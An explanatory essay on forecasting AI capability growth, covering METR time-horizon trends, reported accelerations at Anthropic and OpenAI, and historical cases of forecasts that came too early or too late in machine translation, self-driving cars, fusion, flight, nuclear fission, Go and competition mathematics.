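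When Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's data, the midpoint for base models fell in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened, but horizons have not flattened since. However, the forecast assumed no further breakthrough, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect one. They called continued exponential growth plausible and presented their own account as an alternative, not a firm forecast. A later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a bolder title, but its stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

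*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, fitted four curves to METR's results on the length of tasks AI can complete: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. With steady growth, AI would reach a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, and with the faster of the two accelerating curves, in December 2029. The S-curve almost never reached even one month. Because the data fit all four curves, each forecast depended on which shape the forecaster already believed was right.

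Alexander argues that someone who predicts that a trend will end soon should either model what drives it or accept, by Lindy's law, that it will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. His three examples show that experts can predict the end of a trend too early, but he chose them for that reason, so they do not show how often such predictions are wrong. Someone who predicted in 1976 that the airspeed record would stop rising, for example, would have been right.

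### Signs that AI has sped up

The steady trends have sped up since about 2024. Epoch AI identified the acceleration by comparing how well several curves predicted results held out of the fit. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024, and METR's time horizons grew 40 percent faster after October 2024. Both changes came roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

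Extrapolating the old trend would have led to large errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the best would have been eight hours in November 2026 and 27 hours in late 2027. On METR's figures, AI reached 27 hours about a year earlier than that, although the newer tasks make the comparison approximate. A forecast that horizons would grow by equal amounts instead of equal multiples would have been much further off.

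The most detailed study of a recent change is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

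METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted details that might help competitors. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, so if points near the top of the index represent less real progress than those lower down, the true speed-up is smaller.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company may instead have sped up just once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If that is right, Anthropic's recent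 gains reflect a late start more than a new kind of acceleration.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, shows an even sharper break. It records the log-perplexity of the company's base models. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki believes that progress on this measure is the key to understanding progress in AI.

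In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss had hardly changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

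This partly supports Ge and colleagues, who inferred from the time horizons alone that base models were levelling off while reasoning kept the overall trend going. OpenAI's own record shows such a pause, but they did not foresee that the base models would start to improve again.

Opinions differ on what caused the steep fall. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the new models combined two years of delayed research and unused compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described one of these models in similar terms. If this is right, much of the fall came from clearing a backlog, which the company can do only once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

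Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection and publishes Anthropic's own curve. METR's researchers are still trying to explain why broader indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. They suspect that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

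According to Pachocki's figures, summarized in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, or almost three years at the older one. The measurements support these rates, but not his prediction of where new abilities will appear. As Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI released the graph, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The model at 0.76 shows only where one ability appeared, so the next could come at 0.74 or not before 0.5.

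### AI's part in AI research

How long the new speed lasts depends partly on how much of it comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be moving at only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

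Direct evidence on researchers' productivity is weak. METR noted in July 2026 that Anthropic's staff had reported working about four times as fast with AI, and people in a METR study about twice as fast, but both reports urged caution about such claims. Anthropic's contributors also merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. One of METR's *Notes* argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies a more than twofold speed-up for individual researchers. The speed-up could plausibly be much less than eightfold, because code is only one input to research and people write more of it when it is easier to produce. At OpenAI, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

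More capable AI can do more research, which makes AI more capable still. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into stages. The gains at Anthropic persuaded him that better models supply much more research labor than he had thought. They also count against the view that too little compute for experiments would prevent even a doubling of speed. He still thinks compute may become the limit later, once AI does most of the thinking and experiments take up most of the time.

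The table compares three possibilities. Distance is in years of progress at today's speed.

| Remaining distance | Speed stays the same | Speed doubles once | Speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 100 years | 100 years | 50 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 500 years | 9 years |

The last column assumes that the speed rises smoothly and without interruption. If it did so for a decade, even a very distant goal would arrive in that time, and a straight-line forecast would be wrong by centuries. If the loop weakens after one doubling, the second column applies and the distance matters as much as before. A shortage of compute, data or money could also slow progress below today's speed. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic has moved from the first column to at least the second, but its evidence is equally compatible with all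 three rows.

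## Goals that proved farther away than early progress suggested

Machine translation, self-driving cars and fusion power all advanced quickly at first, then took years or decades longer than their developers had forecast. These cases were chosen for their delays, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail, but they show different ways that forecasts fail.

### Machine translation

In New York on January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English, for example "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." As Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system had 250 vocabulary items (word stems and endings) and six grammar rules. IBM's press release mentioned more than sixty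 sentences, but the reports from the time quote only twelve in total. The organizers had picked the sentences, most of which were short statements about organic chemistry.

Leon Dostert, who led the project at Georgetown, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might well be translating several languages in important fields. Plumb's front-page New York Times article, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (1954), reported "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words a computer could store. But the main difficulty was choosing between possible translations, not storing words. As a dictionary grows, more of its words have several possible translations.

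Funding and staffing grew after the demonstration. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimated that the field had gone from about three full-time researchers and $10,000 a year in 1952 to more than 200 researchers and $3 million in 1958. Early success had convinced many of them that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel, the logician who warned of the first-step fallacy, called this an illusion because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones.

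Bar-Hillel's best-known example is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). A boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a computer could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows how big toy boxes and pens are. When colleagues proposed giving the computer such knowledge, he called the idea of a machine with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". People can infer endless further facts from the ones they know, and nobody had a serious plan for making a machine do the same.

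Bar-Hillel also explained how a progress measure had misled the field. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations, because many of its words are ambiguous. Suppose a program reduces 30,000 possibilities to 81, leaving four ambiguous words with three translations each (3⁴ = 81). A researcher who counts possibilities will think the job is more than 99 percent done, but on a logarithmic scale it is only 57 percent done. Neither figure shows whether the last four words are as hard to resolve as "pen". Bar-Hillel expected the last 20 percent of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80 percent, and a few percent to remain impossible.

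Others came to share his doubts. Anthony Oettinger, who worked on machine translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with the critique (Oettinger, 1963). In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee saw no prospect of a useful system. It noted that the 1954 samples were more readable than the output of programs ten years later, which had to translate text that nobody had selected for them. Most American funding then stopped for more than a decade.

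The problem eventually yielded to methods that did not depend on handwritten rules. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began to estimate probabilities from existing translations, mainly the records of the Canadian parliament in English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

Statistical translation models multiplied the probability that an English sentence would occur at all by the probability of the foreign sentence as a translation of it. Neural networks replaced these models in the mid-2010s, and translation between major languages soon came close to human quality. Large language models have since learned enough about the world from ordinary text to tell whether "pen" means a playpen or a writing pen.

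Dostert's forecast was therefore wrong by about half a century. Bar-Hillel was right about the near future and about the obstacle, but he also argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "altogether". He assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia and the rules of inference by hand. He also warned that a translation can be so fluent that its reader does not notice the mistakes, which is still true in 2026.

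### Self-driving cars

In March 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered just over 7 miles. Progress then came faster than this result suggested. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in October 2005, and in 2007 six vehicles completed about 60 miles on the streets of a former air base, obeying traffic rules among other moving cars.

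Industry leaders began making bold forecasts about self-driving cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for taxi services in 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

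The races had no pedestrians or cyclists, and they were far too short to test reliability. If a car fails at random λ times per mile on average, then

P(no failure in n miles) = e^(−λn)

If a car fails on average λ times per mile, its probability of completing n miles without a failure drops to 5 percent when λn is about 3. Completing n miles without a failure therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the car fails less than 3/n times per mile. For a 60-mile race, that means less than once every 20 miles. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 80 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal accident to show by this method that they are at least as safe.

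Most of the remaining work was in handling rare situations. The table gives an invented example in which there are more kinds of rare problems than common ones.

| Each kind occurs once every | Number of kinds | Combined frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 10 | once every 100 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 100 | once every 100 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1,000 | once every 100 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | 10,000 | once every 100 miles |

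Engineers who solve the ten most common kinds of failure remove a quarter of all failures. To remove the next quarter they have to solve another hundred kinds, and for the last quarter, ten thousand. A test car has to drive a million miles to encounter a typical kind from that last group once. This is the same pattern as Bar-Hillel's last 20 percent. The table exaggerates the difficulty if learning to handle one situation also makes software better at others, as it does to some extent in today's driving systems.

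Two accidents involved situations that self-driving software handled badly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the next year. Ford had already shut down its own self-driving venture.

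Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, and began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. As of late 2026, driverless taxis are an established business in parts of several American and Chinese cities, but they run only in areas their operators have chosen, and remote staff help when a car's software can't determine what to do.

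Opinions differ on how close self-driving cars are to the original goal. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving until 2022, said in October 2025 that they were "nowhere near done", pointing to small fleets and to the people who assist the cars remotely. Waymo's study of 56.7 million driverless miles found far fewer injuries than human drivers cause on comparable roads, though it covered too few miles to compare deaths. Both can be right, since a company can make its cars very safe partly by keeping them off roads they cannot handle.

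### Fusion and the Lawson criterion

Fusion differs from the other two cases because physicists could calculate in the 1950s what their experiments had to achieve. Most power plant designs would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which can stay in the fuel and heat it. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms, and it constantly loses heat. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the plasma must be, and how well it must hold its heat, to produce useful energy.

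A simplified version of the calculation starts with n fuel nuclei per cubic meter, half of each kind, at temperature T. The plasma's energy confinement time, τ, measures how slowly it loses heat. Leaving out losses from radiation, the heating and the loss in each cubic meter are

heating = (n²/4) × r × E

loss = 3nT / τ

Here r measures how readily the nuclei fuse at temperature T, and E is the energy of the helium nucleus. The fuel keeps itself hot if heating is at least as great as loss. Rearranging this condition and multiplying both sides by T gives

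nTτ ≥ 12T² / (rE)

The triple product is density multiplied by temperature and confinement time. The value needed for self-heating changes little over the temperatures that designers aim for, so the triple product alone can track progress toward self-heating. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, include radiation and find that the minimum is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at about 160 million degrees Celsius. Real plasmas are cooler toward the edge and contain impurities, so they need a higher value at the center.

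The table gives results for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine plasma with magnetic fields. The figures come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | TFR | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
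| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2021 | JET | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

From 1969 to 1995 the tokamak record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years on average. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, should reach a value 9.4 times TFTR's, which would take 3.2 more doublings. At the average pace since 1969, a tokamak would have reached that value around 2001. Progress had already slowed by the 1980s, but even at the pace from 1978 to 1995, a doubling every 3.4 years, a tokamak would have reached it by 2006. TFTR still holds the tokamak record, and ITER is projected to reach the higher value in 2039.

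The triple product is an imperfect guide. Wurzel and Hsu point out that TFTR owed its record to ion temperatures above 40 keV, hotter than the range where extra temperature helps most. JET never matched that record, but in 1997 it came closer than TFTR to breaking even, releasing 64 percent as much fusion energy as its heating systems supplied. JET's later experiments were designed to lengthen pulses and prepare for ITER, not to set records. These details change the estimate by only a few years.

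Progress slowed mainly because each further step needed a much more expensive machine. Larger plasmas hold their heat longer, so researchers had kept building larger tokamaks, and the next one would cost billions of dollars. A 1976 American government plan projected that its most generous budget would lead to a demonstration power plant by about 1990, and that its lowest would never lead to one. Spending soon fell far short of the plan's generous budgets, and TFTR closed in 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed a joint reactor in 1985, but ITER's partners did not agree on a site until 2005, and its construction has also been long delayed.

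Private money has since revived the field. Companies have raised almost $10 billion over the past decade (Gibney, 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, is assembling a tokamak called SPARC. Its magnets use a newer superconductor and reach 12.2 tesla, more than twice the field in ITER's plasma. A stronger field can hold a denser plasma, so SPARC can be much smaller. In August, a company writer expected it to start operating "in coming months" (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). If SPARC performs as designed, it will nearly reach ITER's planned triple product about a decade before ITER is due to, and a forecast based on ITER's schedule will have been too pessimistic.

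### Net energy and a power plant

One machine has already passed the break-even point. The National Ignition Facility in California compresses tiny fuel capsules with lasers. In December 2022 it released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the lasers delivered, and in April 2025 it reached 4.13 times. This ratio, the scientific gain Q, does not count the electricity that powers the lasers or the heat that a plant loses when it generates electricity. Wurzel and Hsu give a formula that includes both, and it rearranges to

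electricity produced / electricity used = a × b × (Q + 1)

Here a is the fraction of heat that the plant turns into electricity, and b is the fraction of the electricity used that reaches the plasma or fuel capsule as heating. The table uses typical values of 0.4 for a and, for b, 0.7 with magnets or 0.1 with lasers.

| Scientific gain Q | Ratio with magnets | Ratio with lasers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
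| 4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 28 | 4.0 |

A laser plant with a gain of 4 would generate a fifth of the electricity it used, and the National Ignition Facility's aging lasers are much less efficient than the table assumes. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a gain of at least about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. Lawson's original standard for a useful reactor was a gain of 2, but he made generous assumptions about losses.

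A plant must also make its own tritium, survive years of bombardment by neutrons and sell electricity at a competitive price. The triple product measures none of this. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to connect a 400-megawatt plant called ARC to the grid in the early 2030s and has raised $4 billion in total, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Gibney reports that the company believes its published designs "confirm" that ARC will produce more electricity than it consumes. Some outside researchers want to see results from a working machine first and say that big engineering problems remain.

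### Distance, speed and changes of goal

To find out what went wrong with each forecast, we can ask whether it would have come true if the field had kept up its early pace. The forecast for the physics goal in fusion roughly would have. A forecaster in 1995 knew the remaining distance to within a small factor and had 26 years of data on the speed of progress, but could not know that governments would decline to pay for the next machine on time.

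Machine translation missed an early forecast even though work on it sped up. After a demonstration in 1954, Léon Dostert predicted that machine translation might be working in important areas within five years. Funding grew about 300-fold between 1952 and 1958, and researchers added words and rules much faster than before. But the demonstration had led the field to measure progress by vocabulary and grammar, while the goal also required knowledge of the world. ALPAC's 1966 report did slow the field down, but by then more than twice Dostert's five years had passed.

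The failed forecasts for self-driving cars are more like those for machine translation than those for fusion. Companies had spent billions of dollars by 2020, so a shortage of money does not explain the failure. They knew roughly how reliable a human driver is, but not how many kinds of rare events their cars would have to handle to match that. Unlike the translation researchers of the 1950s, they could keep improving on the same scale, and driverless service in limited areas arrived only a few years late.

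Whether a technology arrived late depends on the goal. A forecast that members of the public would ride in driverless taxis by the end of 2020 came true in Phoenix, while a forecast of cars that can drive anywhere has still not come true. In 1960, Bar-Hillel urged researchers to change their goal and build systems that would help human translators instead of replacing them. He thought such systems could soon be commercially viable. In fusion, the laser experiment of 2022 met a goal that physicists had pursued for decades, but fusion was still not supplying electricity.

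## Goals reached sooner than experts expected

Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and the leading developers of Go programs knew their subjects as well as anyone. Each thought a goal was at least a decade away or impossible, but in each case someone reached it within ten years. These examples are as one-sided as the delays in machine translation and fusion, but they show what a field can look like just before it succeeds.

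### Powered flight

In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, according to Wilbur's November 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, which Great Aviation Quotes reproduces. The brothers were flying two years later, and Wilbur said in the speech that he had avoided predictions ever since. He was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and in later testimony he remembered it as "not within our lifetime". Either way, he had good reason to be discouraged in 1901.

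The brothers had just finished their second season of gliding at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Their new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and when they twisted its wings to turn, it sometimes swung the other way. They had calculated the lift with the standard formula:

lift = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the area of the wings, V is the airspeed, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant k stands for the pressure of moving air. Engineers had used 0.005 for k (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour) since the eighteenth century. The Wrights took C from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer.

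That autumn the Wrights built a small wind tunnel and tested up to two hundred model wings. They concluded that k was closer to 0.0033, which by itself cut the predicted lift by a third. Most of the remaining shortfall came from the shape of their wings. Lilienthal's figures were roughly right for the wing he had tested, but the Wrights had applied them to a shorter, broader one. Their measurements showed that long, narrow wings worked much better. Their 1902 glider had wings 32 feet long and 5 feet wide, instead of 22 by 7, and flew about as they had calculated. A movable rudder fixed the trouble with turning. On December 17, 1903, with an engine and propellers of their own design, they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. By October 1905, according to American Heritage, they could stay up for half an hour.

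Wilbur's guess about the date was too pessimistic even though he largely knew what was missing. Within weeks of his remark to Orville, he told engineers in Chicago that balance and steering were the main unsolved problem, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved it (Wright, 1901, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*).

The record for controlled, powered flight with a pilot on board stood at zero until the day the Wright brothers succeeded. In October 1903, about ten weeks before that day, a machine built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution plunged into the Potomac River. The New York Times then predicted that a working flying machine was one million to ten million years away, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*.

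### Nuclear energy

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that people who hoped to get power from transforming atoms were talking "moonshine". He had known for decades how much energy the nucleus holds, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he even feared its release. He doubted that anyone could get more energy out than they put in, and he was right about the method of the time. When physicists fired protons at lithium, each reaction released about 17 million electronvolts, while the proton that caused it carried less than one million. But far fewer than one proton in a million hit a nucleus, so the beam used much more energy than the reactions released.

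Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, he describes crossing a street soon afterwards and realizing that no beam would be necessary if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Let k now stand for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is less than 1, a single starting neutron produces

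1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons in all, counting itself.

| k | Neutrons from one starting neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A pile of material produces little energy when its k is 0.99 but becomes a nuclear reactor when k rises slightly above 1. Someone measuring the field's progress by useful power would therefore see almost none until the very end.

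Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because an incorrect published value for the mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. He wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements but could not interest anyone in the idea. His 1934 patent application mentioned uranium as an element that might break up and release energy. That same year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and mistook the products for new, heavier elements. The group had split uranium nuclei without knowing it, and nobody understood this for more than four years.

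By late 1938 Szilard, who had believed in a nuclear chain reaction longer than anyone, had run out of elements that might sustain one. On December 21 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned his patent on the idea, that it should be withdrawn because he could not make the process work. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had exposed to neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process that could sustain a chain reaction.

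A chain reaction was possible only if a splitting uranium nucleus also released neutrons. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller recalls that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether it did. Around then Szilard asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that the matter should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When the two asked him what he meant, he said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons, and so of a chain reaction, and put it at ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

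Retellings often turn Fermi's ten percent estimate into 90 percent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes him sound more dogmatic than he was. He was giving odds on a measurement nobody had yet made. He had thought of the possibility himself and was setting up an experiment to test it. The story also rests on Szilard's memory, recorded after Fermi's death. Events with a ten percent probability happen one time in ten, so this forecast is much weaker evidence of bad judgment than Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years.

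On March 3, 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons with a gram of rented radium and saw them in a single afternoon. From then on, physicists could measure the remaining distance. Fermi's group built test piles of uranium and graphite and calculated what k would be in a pile of unlimited size. In 1941 it was 0.87, which was 0.13 short of the 1 needed to sustain a chain reaction. With purer materials, they reached 1.007 in July 1942. Lanouette's *Ideas by Szilard, physics by Fermi* dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction to December 2, 1942, less than four years after Fermi had called it a remote possibility.

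A split uranium nucleus turned out to release about 2.5 neutrons on average. The best arrangement of uranium and graphite in the 1942 reactor had a multiplication factor, k, of roughly 1.07, and k is proportional to the number of neutrons released. With a tenth fewer neutrons, k would have been about 0.96, below the 1 needed to sustain a chain reaction, and no such pile would have worked, however large. Physicists would have needed heavy water or enriched uranium, both far harder to obtain at the time. The date of the first reactor therefore depended on a number that no record of progress in nuclear physics before 1939 contained.

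### The game of Go

In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that programs might need ten more years to beat top players without a handicap. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that experts had thought this feat "at least a decade away". In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

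Unlike flight and nuclear power, computer Go had a long record of visible improvement. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which examined Go along with chess and four other areas, found mostly incremental gains that formed fairly smooth curves. The rate still varied with the methods available. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) explains that faster processors barely helped between about 2000 and 2006. Then a new search method, which judges a move by playing out many simulated games, let programs use the extra power. Late in 2014, programmers began to add deep neural networks.

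Ratings on the Elo scale show the size of AlphaGo's jump. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 230 points, about one amateur rank, gives a 79 percent chance. Silver and colleagues rated the programs in a tournament:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo with 1 graphics processor | 2,181 |
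| AlphaGo with 8 graphics processors | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo with 176 graphics processors | 3,140 |

The largest of these versions was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, a gap of more than five amateur ranks, and Crazy Stone would be expected to win about one game in a thousand against it. How many years of ordinary progress this gap equals depends on which period is used to extrapolate. Between 2007 and 2011 the best programs gained more than one rank a year, so five ranks would have taken less than five years. From 2011 to early 2015 they gained only about one rank in total, and at that pace five ranks would have taken about twenty years.

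Much of the jump came from hardware. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, notes that with a single graphics processor AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the older programs. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while other Go programs usually had one or two. DeepMind made part of this progress by spending far more than anyone had before, which no one could have seen from the earlier trend. But spending alone would have helped less in 2005, when Go programs could not make good use of more processors.

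Go programs also kept improving after they passed human level. The World Economic Forum (2017) gives the best human player a rating of about 3,700 and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, a rating of almost 5,200 after forty days of training. At that gap, the human would win about one game in 5,600.

### Competition mathematics

In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. The best model solved 6.9 percent of them, while a graduate student who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40 percent. The researchers calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size as it had so far, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers) to match that student. GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that the field probably needed new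 methods.

One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, then paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years.

| Middle of | Forecast made in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 13% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 52% |

Steinhardt found the last figure surprisingly high, and was not sure his own range would have reached 50 percent. At the end of June 2022, Google announced that its Minerva model had solved 50.3 percent. The forecasters had expected almost exactly this much progress to take four years, but it took one.

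Minerva was no larger than PaLM, the model Google built it from. PaLM solved 8.8 percent of the problems, and further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised the score to 33.6 percent when the model wrote one solution per problem. The rest of the gain came from having it write many solutions and choosing the most common answer. Hendrycks and his colleagues had therefore been right that size was not enough. Their figure of 10³⁵ parameters estimated how large a model would have to be if only size changed, and within sixteen months Google had found a much quicker method.

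A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, seemed further off. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to win one by 2025. Christiano settled on 8 percent and Yudkowsky on at least 16 percent. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute the next year, specialists put the chance at about 9 percent and superforecasters at about 2 percent.

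In July 2024 two DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold, although they took up to three days on problems that contestants must solve in hours. A year later experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the outcome favors his estimate, but only by a factor of about two.

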